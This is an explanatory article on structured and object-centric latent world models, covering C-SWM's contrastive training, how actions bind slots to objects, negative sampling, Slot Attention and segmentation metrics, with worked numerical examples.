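# Object-centric and structured latent world models: whether their latent states can be read as objects and relations

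## What is a structured latent world model, and what would make it readable?

A world model is a learned model that predicts the next state of an environment, and often the reward, from the current state and an action. Robots and game-playing agents use world models to predict what their actions will do without trying each one. Most of these models compress each image into a list of numbers, the latent state, and make their predictions on that list instead of on raw pixels. In a structured latent world model, the list has separate parts, each meant to stand for one object, and often links between the parts, meant to stand for the ways objects affect each other. Part of the appeal is that a person might be able to read such a state directly and see, for example, where two blocks are and that they are about to collide.

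### The parts of a world model

A latent world model needs an encoder E, which turns the observation x_t into a latent state z_t, and a transition model T, which computes the next latent state from the current one and the action, ẑ_{t+1} = T(z_t, a_t). Because a single image does not show how fast anything is moving, the encoder often takes in earlier images and actions as well. Repeatedly feeding the transition model its own predictions produces a rollout, a sequence of predicted states with no new observations. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, adds that the latent state must change over time and reflect the consequences of actions, which rules out a network that only labels images.

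Many models also have a reward head, which predicts the reward from the latent, and a decoder, which reconstructs the image from it. The decoder matters mostly in training. If the model were trained only to make ẑ_{t+1} match the next encoded state, the encoder could map every image to the same vector and the match would be perfect. Training the model to reconstruct the image prevents this, but other training signals can too, and *MuDreamer* (2024) trains a world model without any reconstruction.

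The structured version splits z_t into K vectors, z_t = (z_t^1, …, z_t^K), called slots, with one slot intended for each object. In *Contrastive Learning of Structured World Models* (Kipf, van der Pol and Welling, 2019), the transition model is a graph neural network (GNN). It computes a message for every pair of slots, adds up the messages that arrive at each slot, and updates the slot from that sum, the slot's own contents and the action on its object. Kipf and colleagues use no decoder and train the model by contrasting real transitions with fake ones.

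### Planning and imagination

An agent can use a world model in two ways. The first is planning, in which the agent tries out many candidate action sequences inside the model, scores each rollout by its predicted reward, carries out the first action of the best one, then observes the world and plans again. TD-MPC2 plans this way in the latent space of a model with no decoder, and *CausalDreamer* (2026) notes that a single TD-MPC2 agent with 317 million parameters learned 80 tasks.

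The other way is to train a policy, a network that maps states directly to actions, on rollouts instead of real experience. Researchers call this learning in imagination. *Efficient World Models with Context-Aware Tokenization* (2024) traces the idea to Richard Sutton's Dyna of 1991, which worked on small tables of states. The modern form dates from 2018, when David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber combined an image compressor, a recurrent network that predicts the next compressed state, and a small linear controller. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) treats that design as the template for later work.

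The best-known descendant is DreamerV3 (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*), the standard example of an unstructured world model and one that structured models are often compared with. A recurrent network keeps a running memory h_t, and an encoder turns each image into a set of discrete variables z_t. Another network predicts z_t from h_t alone, which lets the model continue without images. From h_t and z_t together, the model predicts the reward, whether the episode continues, and the image. An actor network then learns from imagined sequences about 16 steps long, while a critic network estimates the reward beyond them. With one fixed configuration, DreamerV3 beat specialised methods across more than 150 tasks, and it was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human data. No part of its latent state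 is reserved for a particular object, so where it stores information about a ball or a tree depends on training. According to the page for its successor, Dreamer 4 (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*), earlier world models could not accurately predict object interactions in complex environments.

### Two blocks on a line

Suppose a world contains only two blocks on a line, block 1 at position 3 and block 2 at position 7. Latent A stores the positions, (3, 7), and latent B stores their sum and difference, (10, −4). If block 1 moves one step to the right, A becomes (4, 7), with one number changed, and B becomes (11, −3), with both changed.

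The push adds 1 to the first number in A and to both numbers in B. Both rules are exact, so a model built on either latent predicts perfectly over any number of steps. B also loses no information, since half the sum of its two numbers gives block 1 (10 − 4 = 6, half of which is 3) and half their difference gives block 2. But a person watching B sees two numbers change and has no reason to suspect that only one block moved.

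The same argument works for any invertible function φ, not only sums and differences. Any world model can be changed to store φ(z) in place of z, with a new transition model that undoes φ, applies the old rule and then reapplies φ. The new model predicts exactly as well as the old one. The same world therefore has infinitely many equally accurate latents, and prediction accuracy alone cannot favour the one a person could read.

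A stricter standard than accuracy on one task does not distinguish A from B, because both meet it. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, call a model faithful if encoding a state and then predicting gives the same result as letting the world move and then encoding, and if no two states share a latent. The same gap shows up in their simulation of CartPole, a task in which a cart must swing up a pole and balance it. When they scrambled the true state with an invertible nonlinear function and left the dynamics exact, a linear readout recovered the physical variables poorly, while a nonlinear one recovered them completely.

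Although B is harder to read than A, it can make some computations easier. If a block cannot enter an occupied position, a model using A has to compare two numbers to determine whether pushing block 1 to the right will fail, while a model using B only has to check whether the second number is −1.

### Four meanings of "interpretable"

People who call a structured latent interpretable may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one gives little support to the others.

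They may mean that each slot matches one object, so that everything in slot 1 concerns block 1 and nothing about block 1 is stored elsewhere. This is usually called binding. Cutting latent B into two slots, with 10 in one and −4 in the other, gives the model slots but no binding. If a model assigns pixels to slots, researchers can check for binding by comparing the assignment with labelled outlines of the objects. They can also move a single object and count how many slots change. For some models, there are proofs that the slots recover the true objects under stated conditions.

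A slot can be bound to the right object and still be hard to read, so the claim that its contents match the object's properties needs separate evidence. Slot 1 might hold only facts about block 1 but store them as sixteen numbers that mix position, colour and speed. The standard test is to train a probe, a small model that predicts a known property, such as position, from the slot. The simpler the probe that works, the stronger the case that a person could read the property too.

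The edges in a graph neural network do not necessarily show which objects affect each other. In Kipf and colleagues' model, every slot sends a message to every other slot at every step, whether or not the objects interact. Similarly, in *Interaction Networks for Learning about Objects, Relations and Physics* (2016), Battaglia, Pascanu and colleagues gave their network a relation between every pair of bouncing balls, although any given ball was in a collision on fewer than 1% of the time steps. Showing that edges match real interactions requires a model that can leave edges out, along with either a simulator whose true interactions are known or experiments that push one object and watch the others. Passive video is weak evidence. Kim points to the standard result in causal inference that, without further assumptions, watching a system does not settle what it would have done under different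 actions.

The last claim is that the model's predictions and the agent's decisions depend on the slots in the way they appear to. This matters most to anyone who wants to know why an agent acted, and the two uses of a world model differ here. A planner chooses an action because a rollout scored well, so that rollout is part of the reason. DreamerV3's actor chooses from the current state without looking ahead, so running the model forward to explain the choice shows a predicted future that played no part in it.

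In tests on three simple, deterministic environments, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found that a good reward does not guarantee accurate predictions. They compared rollouts with the latents that the encoder computes from what actually happened, where 100% means perfect agreement. On CartPole from images, TD-MPC2 scored 29.6% ten steps ahead, against 97.4% when it received the true physical variables. Task-trained models like TD-MPC2 could still solve their tasks with very low scores, possibly, they suggest, because the policy and value networks carry predictive information that the transition model lacks. LeWM, a planner whose model learns without rewards, showed the reverse. It scored 96.7% from images but earned a reward of 151, against 757 with the true variables, because swinging up the pole takes longer than its rollouts remain accurate. The paper offers these results as counterexamples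 rather than a general law. For a structured model, the direct evidence comes from deleting, swapping or editing one slot and checking whether the predictions and behaviour change as the slot's apparent meaning implies.

### Where the idea came from

Battaglia and colleagues' interaction network was readable because people specified its objects. For a sender object o_1 and a receiver o_2 with a relation r between them, such as a spring, one function computes the effect, e = f_R(o_1, o_2, r), and another updates the receiver, o_2′ = f_O(o_2, e). The network reuses both functions for every pair and every object, so the number of objects can vary. After training on systems of 6 gravitating bodies, it ran on systems of 3 and 12. Although it was trained only to predict one step ahead, it could produce plausible rollouts thousands of steps long. But it needed each object's state and a list of relations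 as input, which a camera does not supply.

A separate line of work tried to find objects in images without labels. Attend-Infer-Repeat (2016) used a recurrent network that attended to one object at a time and recorded what it was, where it was and whether it was present. *MONet* (2019) dropped this fixed what-where-presence format. According to *Representation Matters* (2020), its attention network divides the image into masks, a shared autoencoder compresses and redraws each masked piece, and the pieces must add up to the original image. This produces slots but doesn't model how they change. COBRA added an action-conditioned transition model on top of similar slots, but without interactions between them. Kipf and colleagues added the interactions and dropped the pixel loss, arguing that a model trained with it can miss something small but important, such as a bullet in an Atari game, and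 waste capacity on a static background.

In *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) described the problem these efforts share. They used the neuroscience term "binding problem" for the inability of ordinary neural networks to dynamically and flexibly combine information distributed across the network. They split the problem into forming objects from raw input (segregation), keeping information about different objects apart (representation), and using the objects to build new inferences and predictions (composition). They illustrated the representation problem with a network that has one feature for each colour and one for each kind of fruit. A red apple and a green pear together activate "red", "green", "apple" and "pear", but so do a green apple and a red pear. Researchers call this ambiguity the superposition catastrophe.

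Latent B does not have this problem. B mixes the two blocks, but anyone who knows the formula can recover them, whereas the fruit network has permanently lost the pairing. Slots are meant to solve both problems, though Greff and colleagues wanted them to help networks generalise to new combinations of objects, and readability was not their main concern. They also saw a problem with slots. If all slots share a format, so that knowledge about one object carries over to another, nothing in a slot's make-up determines which object it should hold.

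### Why not just probe an unstructured model?

If B contains the block positions, perhaps it makes sense to train the most accurate unstructured model available and look for the objects afterwards. This sometimes works. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) probed two world models without slots, IRIS and DIAMOND, on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. A linear probe on IRIS in Breakout recovered the paddle position almost perfectly (R² above 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average). It recovered the ball's horizontal position fairly well (0.85) and its vertical position poorly (0.58). Zhang also pushed the hidden state along the directions the probes had found, and harder pushes changed the model's predictions more. This is weak evidence that the model uses those directions as ball and paddle positions, since a harder push in almost any direction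 would probably change the predictions more. The study did not check whether the predicted ball moved to where the edit should have put it.

In *Next state prediction gives rise to entangled, yet compositional representations of objects*, Saanum, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2024) trained Kipf and colleagues' slotted model and a version with the same loss but no slots on five datasets of moving objects. The version without slots predicted about as well, and often better. They then changed one object at a time and used a linear classifier to identify the changed object from the absolute change in each number of the latent. With the most training data, the classifier was close to 100% accurate on the two simplest datasets and about 70% accurate on the harder ones. The objects' codes still overlapped, and they suggest that the overlap may help because the model then represents similar movements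 of different objects in similar ways.

This challenges the case for slots, because the added structure may be unnecessary if objects appear in the latent anyway. But a probe needs information about the objects that may not be available. Zhang's labels came from the game console's memory, which records where the ball is, and Saanum and colleagues had to build test scenes in which only one known object changed. A robot in a kitchen has no record like the console's. A probe also finds only what someone thought to look for, and only in a form that its test can detect. Saanum and colleagues' test would fail on latent B, because pushing either block changes both numbers by 1 in absolute value. The classifier would be guessing, even though a linear formula recovers both positions exactly.

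Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, go further and argue that training must encourage explanatory structure, which cannot simply be extracted afterwards. Their starkest example is a set of models, trained by other researchers, that predicted planetary orbits accurately but showed no sign of having learned Newtonian mechanics. Their conclusion looks too strong for object positions in simple games, given what the probes found, but it is more plausible for relations and laws, which are harder to label and which models can more easily do without.

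Slots divide the latent vector into parts that a reader can inspect before anyone has labels. The reader still has to work out which slot represents the ball, and the division alone doesn't guarantee that each slot represents one object. A model with two slots could in principle store the sum of two objects' positions in one slot and the difference in the other. Whether it does depends on what each slot receives when an agent acts and on what the training rewards.

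## How can a model find objects by predicting the effects of actions?

The contrastively trained structured world model (C-SWM) of Kipf and colleagues (2019) learns from recorded steps, each consisting of an image, the agent's action and the next image, without object labels. It is trained to predict how each slot of its latent state changes when the agent acts. In some worlds, each slot comes to describe one object as a result. The test worlds are simple by current standards, but the follow-up experiments show unusually clearly what makes a slot correspond to an object.

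### From an image to a prediction

The encoder first uses a convolutional network to turn the image into K feature maps, one for each slot. Each map is a grid of numbers between 0 and 1 that serves as an object mask. If the values in map 2 are near 1 where the green square is and near 0 everywhere else, slot 2 describes the green square. A second network, the object encoder, then compresses each map into the slot vector z_t^k. All the slots share this network, so the same mask gives the same vector in any slot.

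The GNN transition model described earlier consists of an edge function, which computes the messages, and a node function, which computes how each slot should change:

e^(i,j) = f_edge(z_t^i, z_t^j)

Δz^j = f_node(z_t^j, a_t^j, Σ_{i≠j} e^(i,j))

The predicted next slot is z_t^j + Δz^j. Suppose an agent tries to push block 1 into a cell that block 2 occupies. The node function for slot 1 receives the push and a message from slot 2, which can encode that the cell is full, so the function can output a change of zero. Without the messages, it would have no information about block 2 and would wrongly predict that block 1 moves.

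### Training without pixels

Kipf and colleagues adapted their loss from TransE, a method for storing facts as vectors, in which the vector for a subject plus the vector for a relation should land near the vector for the object. In C-SWM, the current state plus the effect of the action should land near the next state. The loss has two terms:

H = (1/K) Σ_k d(ẑ_{t+1}^k, z_{t+1}^k)

H̃ = (1/K) Σ_k d(z̃^k, z_{t+1}^k)

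L = H + max(0, γ − H̃)

Here d is the squared distance between two vectors, z̃ is the encoding of a random state from the recorded experience, and γ is a margin set to 1. The first term pulls the prediction towards the encoding of the true next state. The second, called the hinge term, pushes random states away from the true next state until they are at least γ from it on average, then drops to zero.

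Suppose a model with two slots predicts the states (1, 0) and (0, 2). The true next states are (1, 0.1) and (0, 2), and the random states are (1, 1) and (0, 2). The squared prediction errors are 0.1² = 0.01 and 0, so H = 0.01/2 = 0.005. The squared distances between the random and true states are 0.9² = 0.81 and 0, so H̃ = 0.81/2 = 0.405. The hinge term is 1 − 0.405 = 0.595, and the loss is 0.600. Almost all of the loss comes from the random state being too close to the true one, so training would mostly change the encoder to spread these states apart.

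The hinge term keeps the encoder from ignoring the image, as a decoder does in other models. If the encoder mapped every image to the same vector, H and H̃ would both be zero and the loss would stay at 1. The loss does not directly weight objects by their size in pixels, and encoding a static background would not help to separate random states from true ones.

The hinge applies only to the second term. Kipf and colleagues also tried putting the whole loss inside the hinge, as max(0, γ + H − H̃), but a model can lower that loss by making all its vectors longer, which increases H̃ without improving any prediction. Ten steps ahead, this version's accuracy was 12.6%, against 99.9% for the original.

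### Scores in small worlds

These accuracies are Hits at Rank 1. Each test encodes a starting image, applies the transition model for some number of steps, and compares the predicted latent with the encodings of the true resulting state and many reference states. Hits at Rank 1 is the share of tests in which the true state is closest to the prediction. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) averages 1 divided by the true state's rank, which gives partial credit when the true state is not the closest. If the true state ranks first, second and fourth in three tests, Hits at Rank 1 is 33.3% and MRR is 58.3%.

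Kipf and colleagues used five environments, all with small images and data from an agent acting at random. In 2D shapes, five objects of different shapes and colours sit on a 5×5 grid, and the agent moves one of them by one cell at each step unless the edge or another object blocks it. 3D blocks has the same rules drawn in perspective, so that objects partly hide each other. The others were the Atari games Pong and Space Invaders and a simulation of three bodies moving under gravity. On 2D shapes, they also removed one part of the model at a time (Hits at Rank 1, in %):

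| Version | 1 step ahead | 10 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Full C-SWM | 100 | 99.9 |
| No messages between slots | 99.9 | 89.7 |
| One undivided latent instead of slots | 54.5 | 24.1 |
| Pixel reconstruction instead of the contrastive loss | 49.9 | 1.4 |
| Separate autoencoder, then a transition model | 98.7 | 6.5 |

The autoencoder and the model without messages score almost perfectly one step ahead, and differences appear only in longer rollouts. The grid has about 6.4 million possible arrangements, so the models could not have memorised them from 100,000 training steps. The undivided latent's low score is weaker evidence for slots than it appears, because Saanum and colleagues' version without slots predicted well. The undivided latent here had only ten numbers, as many as the five slots combined, which may have been too few for a model that had to work out the objects' separate movements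 by itself.

C-SWM did much worse outside the grids. In Pong, it scored best ten steps ahead with one slot (11.5%), compared with 9.5% for three slots and 5.3% for five. In Space Invaders, it scored 11.8% with five slots and 6.0% with either three or one. On three-body physics, C-SWM beat the autoencoder by 75.5% to 67.9% at ten steps, but the two were level at five. If extra slots make Pong predictions worse, the slots are probably not dividing the game into paddles and a ball. Someone also has to choose the number of slots before training.

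In the grid worlds, each slot holds two numbers, so Kipf and colleagues could plot its contents. They kept the other objects still, plotted a point for the encoding of one object at each position, and drew lines for the predicted moves between positions. The points formed a lattice that matched the real grid, except that it was randomly rotated or mirrored. Where another object blocked a cell, the model correctly predicted that the moving object would not enter it. A version trained on pixels did not form this regular lattice.

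The loss depends only on distances, which stay the same when a slot's contents are rotated or reflected, so it does not align the slot's axes with those of the real grid. This makes the map slightly harder to read, but someone can work out its orientation by pushing the object once to the right and once upwards. Unlike the sum-and-difference latent for two blocks, each slot mixes only the coordinates of a single object.

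The Atari latents were harder to interpret. Kipf and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that objects in these games play different roles and that an action affects one object directly and many others indirectly. Results for Atari and the physics simulation also varied with the random starting weights, but the grid results were stable.

### Which slot receives the action

The format of the actions explains much of the difference. In the grid worlds, an action specifies an object and a direction, and the model receives it as five separate vectors, one for each slot. If the agent moves object 3 to the left, slot 3 receives "left" and every other slot receives zeros. The order is fixed, so actions on object 3 always go to slot 3.

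The edge function does not receive the action, and the GNN passes messages only once per step, so only slot 3 has information about a push on object 3. If the encoder stored that object's position in slot 1, the model could not predict its movement, because slot 1 would receive zeros when the object moved. If slot 3 also held the position of object 1, the model would predict that position incorrectly whenever object 1 moved. Storing the sum of two blocks' positions in one slot and the difference in another fails for the same reason, because pushing block 1 changes both values but one of the slots receives zeros. With these labels, a model that predicts well has to put each object in its own slot.

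The action labels are a form of supervision, because they specify how many objects can move and which one moved at every step. A camera and a robot's motor commands would not normally supply this information. Kipf and colleagues describe the model as discovering objects without direct supervision, which is true of the images, since nobody labels which pixels belong to which object.

The other environments lack these labels. In the Atari games, every slot receives a copy of the same action, and the three-body simulation has no actions. Kipf and colleagues acknowledge that the physics model can store identical content in every slot and ignore the interactions, which would make it an unstructured model with redundant parts.

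Löwe, Greff and colleagues (2020) argue in *Learning Object-Centric Video Models by Contrasting Sets* that this is a general flaw in losses that compare slots one at a time, because such a loss is the same whether each slot holds a different object or all of them hold the same one. In the worked example above, if both slots stored block 1, H would be 0.01, H̃ would be 0.81 and the loss would be 0.20, lower than the 0.600 for the model that stores both blocks. The loss is lower because block 2 has the same position in the true and random states, so storing it does nothing to separate them. Over many random states, C-SWM's loss does slightly favour storing more objects, since a random state is less likely to match the true one on all of them. But this advantage disappears once the stored objects are enough to tell the states apart.

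To fix this, Löwe and colleagues combined all the slots into one vector before comparing, so that the slots had to describe the whole scene together. They tested this on videos of three bouncing balls, without actions, and measured how well the slots separated the balls using the foreground adjusted Rand index (FG-ARI), where 1 means perfect agreement with the true outlines and 0 means chance. With the Slot Attention encoder, the score was 0.75 for the new loss and 0.17 for the slot-by-slot loss. With an encoder like C-SWM's, the slot-by-slot loss scored 0.35 and the new loss made no clear difference, so the improvement also depended on the encoder. Training on pixel reconstruction still did better, at 0.85. *Slot Contrastive Networks* (2020) tackled the duplication more directly, by adding a loss term that rewards slots for being distinguishable from each other. *Temporally Consistent Object-Centric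 Learning by Contrasting Slots* (2024) later added a similar term to a video model that also learns by reconstructing image features. The term pulls a slot towards the same slot in the next frame and pushes it away from every other slot, which penalizes copying one object into all the slots.

### What happens when the labels are missing

Biza, Platt and colleagues (2022), in *Binding Actions to Objects in World Models*, tested the role of the labels by removing them. They kept the grid worlds but described each action by the object's position and the direction of the move, instead of the object's number. This is closer to the information a robot would have, since it knows where it is pushing.

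C-SWM's score on 2D shapes fell to 1.5% for predictions ten steps ahead. The correlation between the contents of different slots was 1.00, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that the slots carry the same information. All five slots had ended up with the same content, which the loss allows. The model could in principle have done better, because a node function can compare the position in the action with the position in its slot, but training did not produce that solution.

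To fix this, they use hard attention, which scores each slot against the action, assigns the action to one slot, and gives the other slots zeros. During training, the model averages the loss over every possible assignment, weighted by its probability. At test time, it uses the most likely assignment. This raised the ten-step score to 93.4% and cut the correlation between slots to 0.08. On the 3D version, the score rose from 2.0% to 79.2%, though it varied widely between runs. A softer version, which spreads the action over several slots, did not help on either grid. The improvement came from building in the assumption that every action moves one object, which is true in these grids but not in most other environments.

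In Pong and Space Invaders, neither kind of attention made much difference, and the slots stayed highly correlated (0.67 to 0.87). Biza and colleagues suggest that the player's actions directly affect only the paddle or spaceship, which leaves too little information to separate everything else. This is a serious limit on the approach, because an agent's actions can help to pick out the things it can move but provide much less information about a ball, an opponent or a passing car.

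Soft attention did better on a simulated robot arm stacking six cubes. The images were already divided by object, so the model only had to work out which objects an action affected. Soft attention improved predictions when the GNN had one or two layers, but the advantage disappeared with more layers. The attention weights were also readable, with the highest on the cube the arm was handling and small weights on the cubes below it, which can shift when another lands on top.

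### Random states that are too easy

The choice of random states also matters. In *The Impact of Negative Sampling on Contrastive Structured World Models*, Biza, van der Pol and Kipf (2021) made two of the five objects in the grid worlds immovable and left everything else unchanged, including the labelled actions. The ten-step score on 2D shapes fell from about 100% to 14%.

They found that the model had encoded only the two immovable objects. These can occupy 600 different pairs of cells and stay put throughout an episode, so their positions nearly always show whether two states come from the same episode. Random states almost always come from a different episode, so encoding these positions was enough to satisfy the hinge term. Predicting the future was also trivial because the encoded objects never moved. The model therefore achieved a low loss without learning anything about the effects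 of actions.

Taking half of the random states from the same episode fixed this. Immovable objects are in the same place in two states from the same episode, so the model can tell the states apart only by encoding the objects that move. The score recovered to 95.8%.

In the original Atari data, every recording starts at the same point in the game, so states from the same moment in different recordings look alike. Using these as the random states made the task harder and roughly doubled the ten-step scores. With three slots, Pong rose from 9.1% to 23.9%. Better training settings alone raised Pong to 19.0%, so some of this gain didn't require the new sampling. When Biza and colleagues ran the original model 20 times instead of four, five slots no longer had an advantage over three in Space Invaders (16.3% against 17.0%).

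Hits at Rank 1 has a similar weakness to the loss, because the score depends on which reference states the prediction is compared with. When Biza and colleagues collected more varied Atari data, the scores went up because very different states are easy to tell apart. On this data, five-slot C-SWM scored 96.4% for Space Invaders ten steps ahead, but only 17.5% when the reference states came from the same episode. An episode has only about ten states, so guessing would score roughly 10%. The 96.4% mostly measured whether the model could recognise the episode, and very little of it reflected how well the model predicted the spaceship's movements. The same caution applies to any score computed in a model's own latent space.

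### New objects and new combinations

One argument for slots is that a model that represents objects separately should work on new arrangements of them. Kipf and colleagues tested this on new positions of the same five objects, which is the easiest version of the test.

Zhao, Kong and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Compositional Generalization in Object-Oriented World Modeling*, drew five objects for each scene from a larger library and tested on combinations that had not appeared in training. With a library of 20 objects, a five-slot C-SWM had a five-step MRR of 100% on the training scenes and 32.2% on new ones, because it had memorised which action controlled which slot in each training scene. Giving C-SWM one slot for every object in the library raised the MRR on new scenes to 99.9%, but it needed 8.1 GB of memory instead of 1.5 GB and ran out of memory at 30 objects. Their own model, which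 keeps the number of slots small and learns a table that matches actions to slots, reached 75.1%. The actions still came with a fixed label for each library object, so the model had to learn which slot each label belonged to.

That study used only familiar objects. In *Generalization properties of contrastive world models*, Ramakrishnan, Cotton and colleagues (2024) tested objects with new colours, new shapes or new pairings of familiar colours and shapes. One-step predictions held up fairly well when only one object changed, but scores fell as more objects changed and as rollouts became longer. The failure was visible in the feature maps, where a map that had picked out a single object in training now responded to several. When one object moved, the model updated several slots.

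This hurts readability as well as accuracy, because someone who had checked the slots on familiar scenes would still read them as separate objects. It also fits a limitation that Kipf and colleagues stated. The encoder finds an object by its appearance, so slot 2 represents whatever looks like the green square. For the same reason, the encoder cannot separate two identical objects, such as the aliens in Space Invaders. Slot Attention later addressed this problem by making slots compete for parts of the image.

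C-SWM has two other acknowledged limits. It predicts a single outcome, so it cannot represent chance. When one of the five objects moved at random, the ten-step score fell from 99.9% to 90.4%. It also has no memory and assumes that the current input contains everything needed to predict the next state. An object that goes behind another or leaves the screen may drop out of the latent state.

### Making the maps easier to read

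*Towards an Interpretable Latent Space in Structured Models for Video Prediction* (Gupta, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) adds training losses meant to make the latent state readable. These push each feature map towards a single round blob, whose centre gives the object's position, and penalise overlap between maps. Another loss pushes the next position towards the current position plus an estimated velocity. The method needs no labels for object positions, but it assumes that objects are compact and that each has one location.

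Gupta and colleagues tested their method on shapes bouncing around a grid and on three-body physics, all without actions. C-SWM's feature maps were blurred in most of these worlds, as one would expect if the labelled actions had done much to sharpen them in the original grids. The new maps were sharper in all four environments. Predictions improved in the three grid environments but got worse on three-body physics, where motion depends on how the bodies pull on each other, so the model with the more readable state was the less accurate simulator there. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to their simple velocity estimate.

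### Later models without a decoder

C-SWM's results are now dated, but researchers still train world models without decoders, and some newer models have dropped the random states too. A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, also predicts encodings instead of pixels, and *Do-JEPA* (2026) notes that JEPAs now underlie action-conditioned video models and planners. LeWM, the planner from the CartPole comparison, is a JEPA that learns from pixels. It replaces C-SWM's random states with a penalty on the latents, but it has no slots. *Causal-JEPA* (2026) does use slots, and it hides those of some objects and trains the model to predict them from the rest. Its performance depends on the quality of the encoder that produces the slots, so the encoder now has to find the objects, a task C-SWM left largely to the labelled actions.

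## How do slot-based models assign parts of an image to slots and follow them over time?

C-SWM needed labelled actions to match its slots to objects, and it could not separate two identical objects. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced Slot Attention, a component that divides a single image into slots without action labels and can give identical objects separate slots. Many later world models get their slots from Slot Attention or its extension to video.

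### How the slots divide an image

A convolutional network first turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, h_n for location n, and adds a code for each location's position. Slot Attention then draws K starting slots at random from a single Gaussian distribution, whose mean and spread it learns in training. In each round it computes, for every location n and slot k:

m_{n,k} = key(h_n) · query(z^k) / √D

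A_{n,k} = exp(m_{n,k}) / Σ_l exp(m_{n,l})

u^k = Σ_n A_{n,k} value(h_n) / Σ_n A_{n,k}

It then replaces z^k with GRU(z^k, u^k) and starts the next round. Key, query and value are learned linear maps, and D is the length of the vectors that key and query produce. The number m_{n,k} measures how well location n matches slot k. The second line turns these matches into shares that add up to 1 across the slots, so if slot 1 takes 90% of a location, the other slots divide the remaining 10%. Researchers describe this as competition between the slots. Ordinary attention instead makes each slot's weights add up to 1 across the locations, so several slots could concentrate on one place while none covered another.

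For each slot, the third line averages the features across locations, weighted by the slot's share of each. The GRU (gated recurrent unit), a small network, then mixes the slot's old contents with the new average in learned proportions. Locatello and colleagues used three rounds during training.

In a simple example, an image has two red locations with features (1, 0) and two blue locations with features (0, 1). Two slots start at (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). To keep the arithmetic short, the example leaves out the learned maps and the GRU and multiplies each match by 5. At a red location, the matches are 0.6 and 0.4, so slot 1 gets 73% and slot 2 gets 27%. At a blue location, the shares are reversed. Averaging moves slot 1 to (0.73, 0.27), and its share of the red locations rises to 91% in the second round and 98% in the third. The slots started only slightly different but now divide the image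 almost entirely by colour. If both had started at (0.5, 0.5), every share would have stayed at 50%, so the slots must start with different values to separate.

All the slots come from the same distribution and pass through the same networks, so any slot can take any object, and slots can be added after training. Locatello and colleagues trained a model with seven slots on scenes of up to six objects, then ran it with eleven slots on scenes of up to ten, and it still separated the objects well. However, slot numbers have no fixed meaning. A red cube may end up in slot 2 on one run and in slot 5 on the next, so anyone reading the slots has to work out what each one holds every time.

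Slot Attention closely resembles soft k-means clustering. K-means alternates between assigning each data point to the nearest of K centres and moving each centre to the average of its points, and the soft version divides each point among several centres. In Slot Attention, the slots act as the centres, but a learned similarity measure replaces distance and a learned update replaces the plain average. Each slot therefore summarises locations with similar features. Whether those locations make up an object depends on the features, which depend on the training objective.

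### Learning by redrawing the image

Locatello and colleagues trained Slot Attention as part of an autoencoder. The decoder processes each slot separately. It copies the slot to every position on a grid, adds position codes, and produces a full image and a mask. The decoder then normalizes the masks to sum to 1 across slots at each pixel, and adds up the slots' images weighted by these masks to get the final image. The loss is the squared difference between this image and the original, so training needs no object labels.

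This loss also has no explicit term for objects. It favours them because cubes and balls recur in many scenes in different combinations, so describing each one separately is easier than describing half a cube together with half a ball.

On CLEVR6, a dataset of rendered scenes with up to six simple solids, the masks scored an FG-ARI of 0.99, compared with 0.60 when an ordinary network replaced Slot Attention. Scores on two other simple datasets were 0.91 and close to 1. The second of these excludes one run in five, in which the model cut the images into stripes. Locatello and colleagues point out that this run was easy to spot during training because its reconstruction error was much higher. Even successful models usually spread a plain background over all the slots, so a slot that describes a ball may also contain some of the wall behind it.

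Slot Attention can also learn to separate objects without being trained to reconstruct the image. When it was trained to predict the properties of up to ten labelled objects, its attention masks scored 0.78, although the labels didn't include which pixels belonged to which object.

### Two scores for the masks

FG-ARI ignores the background and looks at every pair of foreground pixels. Let S be the number of pairs that both the labels and the slots put together, P the number that the labels put together, and Q the number that the slots put together. With N pairs in total, chance alone would produce an overlap of about E = P × Q / N, and the score is:

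FG-ARI = (S − E) / ((P + Q)/2 − E)

Suppose six foreground pixels belong to two objects of three pixels each. There are 15 pairs of pixels, and in 6 of them both pixels belong to the same object, so P is 6. If the slots match the objects, S and Q are also 6 and the score is 1. If the model instead splits one object, with two pixels in one slot and the third in a separate slot, S and Q are both 4. Then E is 1.6, and the score is (4 − 1.6) / (5 − 1.6), or about 0.71. If one slot contains all six pixels, Q is 15, S and E are both 6, and the score is 0.

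Mean best overlap (mBO) compares whole masks. For each labelled object, it finds the slot mask with the largest overlap, measured as the area that the two share divided by the area that at least one of them covers. It then averages this number over the objects. In the split case, one object has an overlap of 1 and the other has 2/3, which gives an mBO of 0.83. Background pixels count here, so a slot whose mask spills over an object's edges loses points:

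| What the slots cover | FG-ARI | mBO |
|---|---|---|
| One slot for each object | 1 | 1 |
| One object split two to one | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| One slot for both objects | 0 | 0.5 |
| One slot for each object, each also covering three background pixels | 1 | 0.5 |

The last two rows have the same mBO, although only one of the models has separated the objects. FG-ARI differs between them but does not measure the spill into the background, so researchers usually report both metrics.

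### Rebuilding features instead of pixels

Pixel reconstruction works poorly when objects have complex textures. In *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning*, Seitzer, Horn and colleagues (2022) tested it on MOVi, a set of simulated scenes with scanned household objects in front of photographic backgrounds, and found that Slot Attention's masks were about as good as dividing the image into regular blocks. They argue that a model can quickly reduce its pixel error by matching colours, so it has little pressure to find objects.

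DINOSAUR trains its slots to contain enough information for the decoder to rebuild image features instead of pixels. The features come from DINO, a vision network already trained without labels on a large image collection, which produces one feature vector for each small patch. Patches of the same object tend to have similar DINO features even where their colours differ. DINOSAUR separated objects much better than models trained to rebuild pixels, both on MOVi and on photographs. *QASA* lists feature reconstruction among the main extensions of Slot Attention, along with more powerful decoders.

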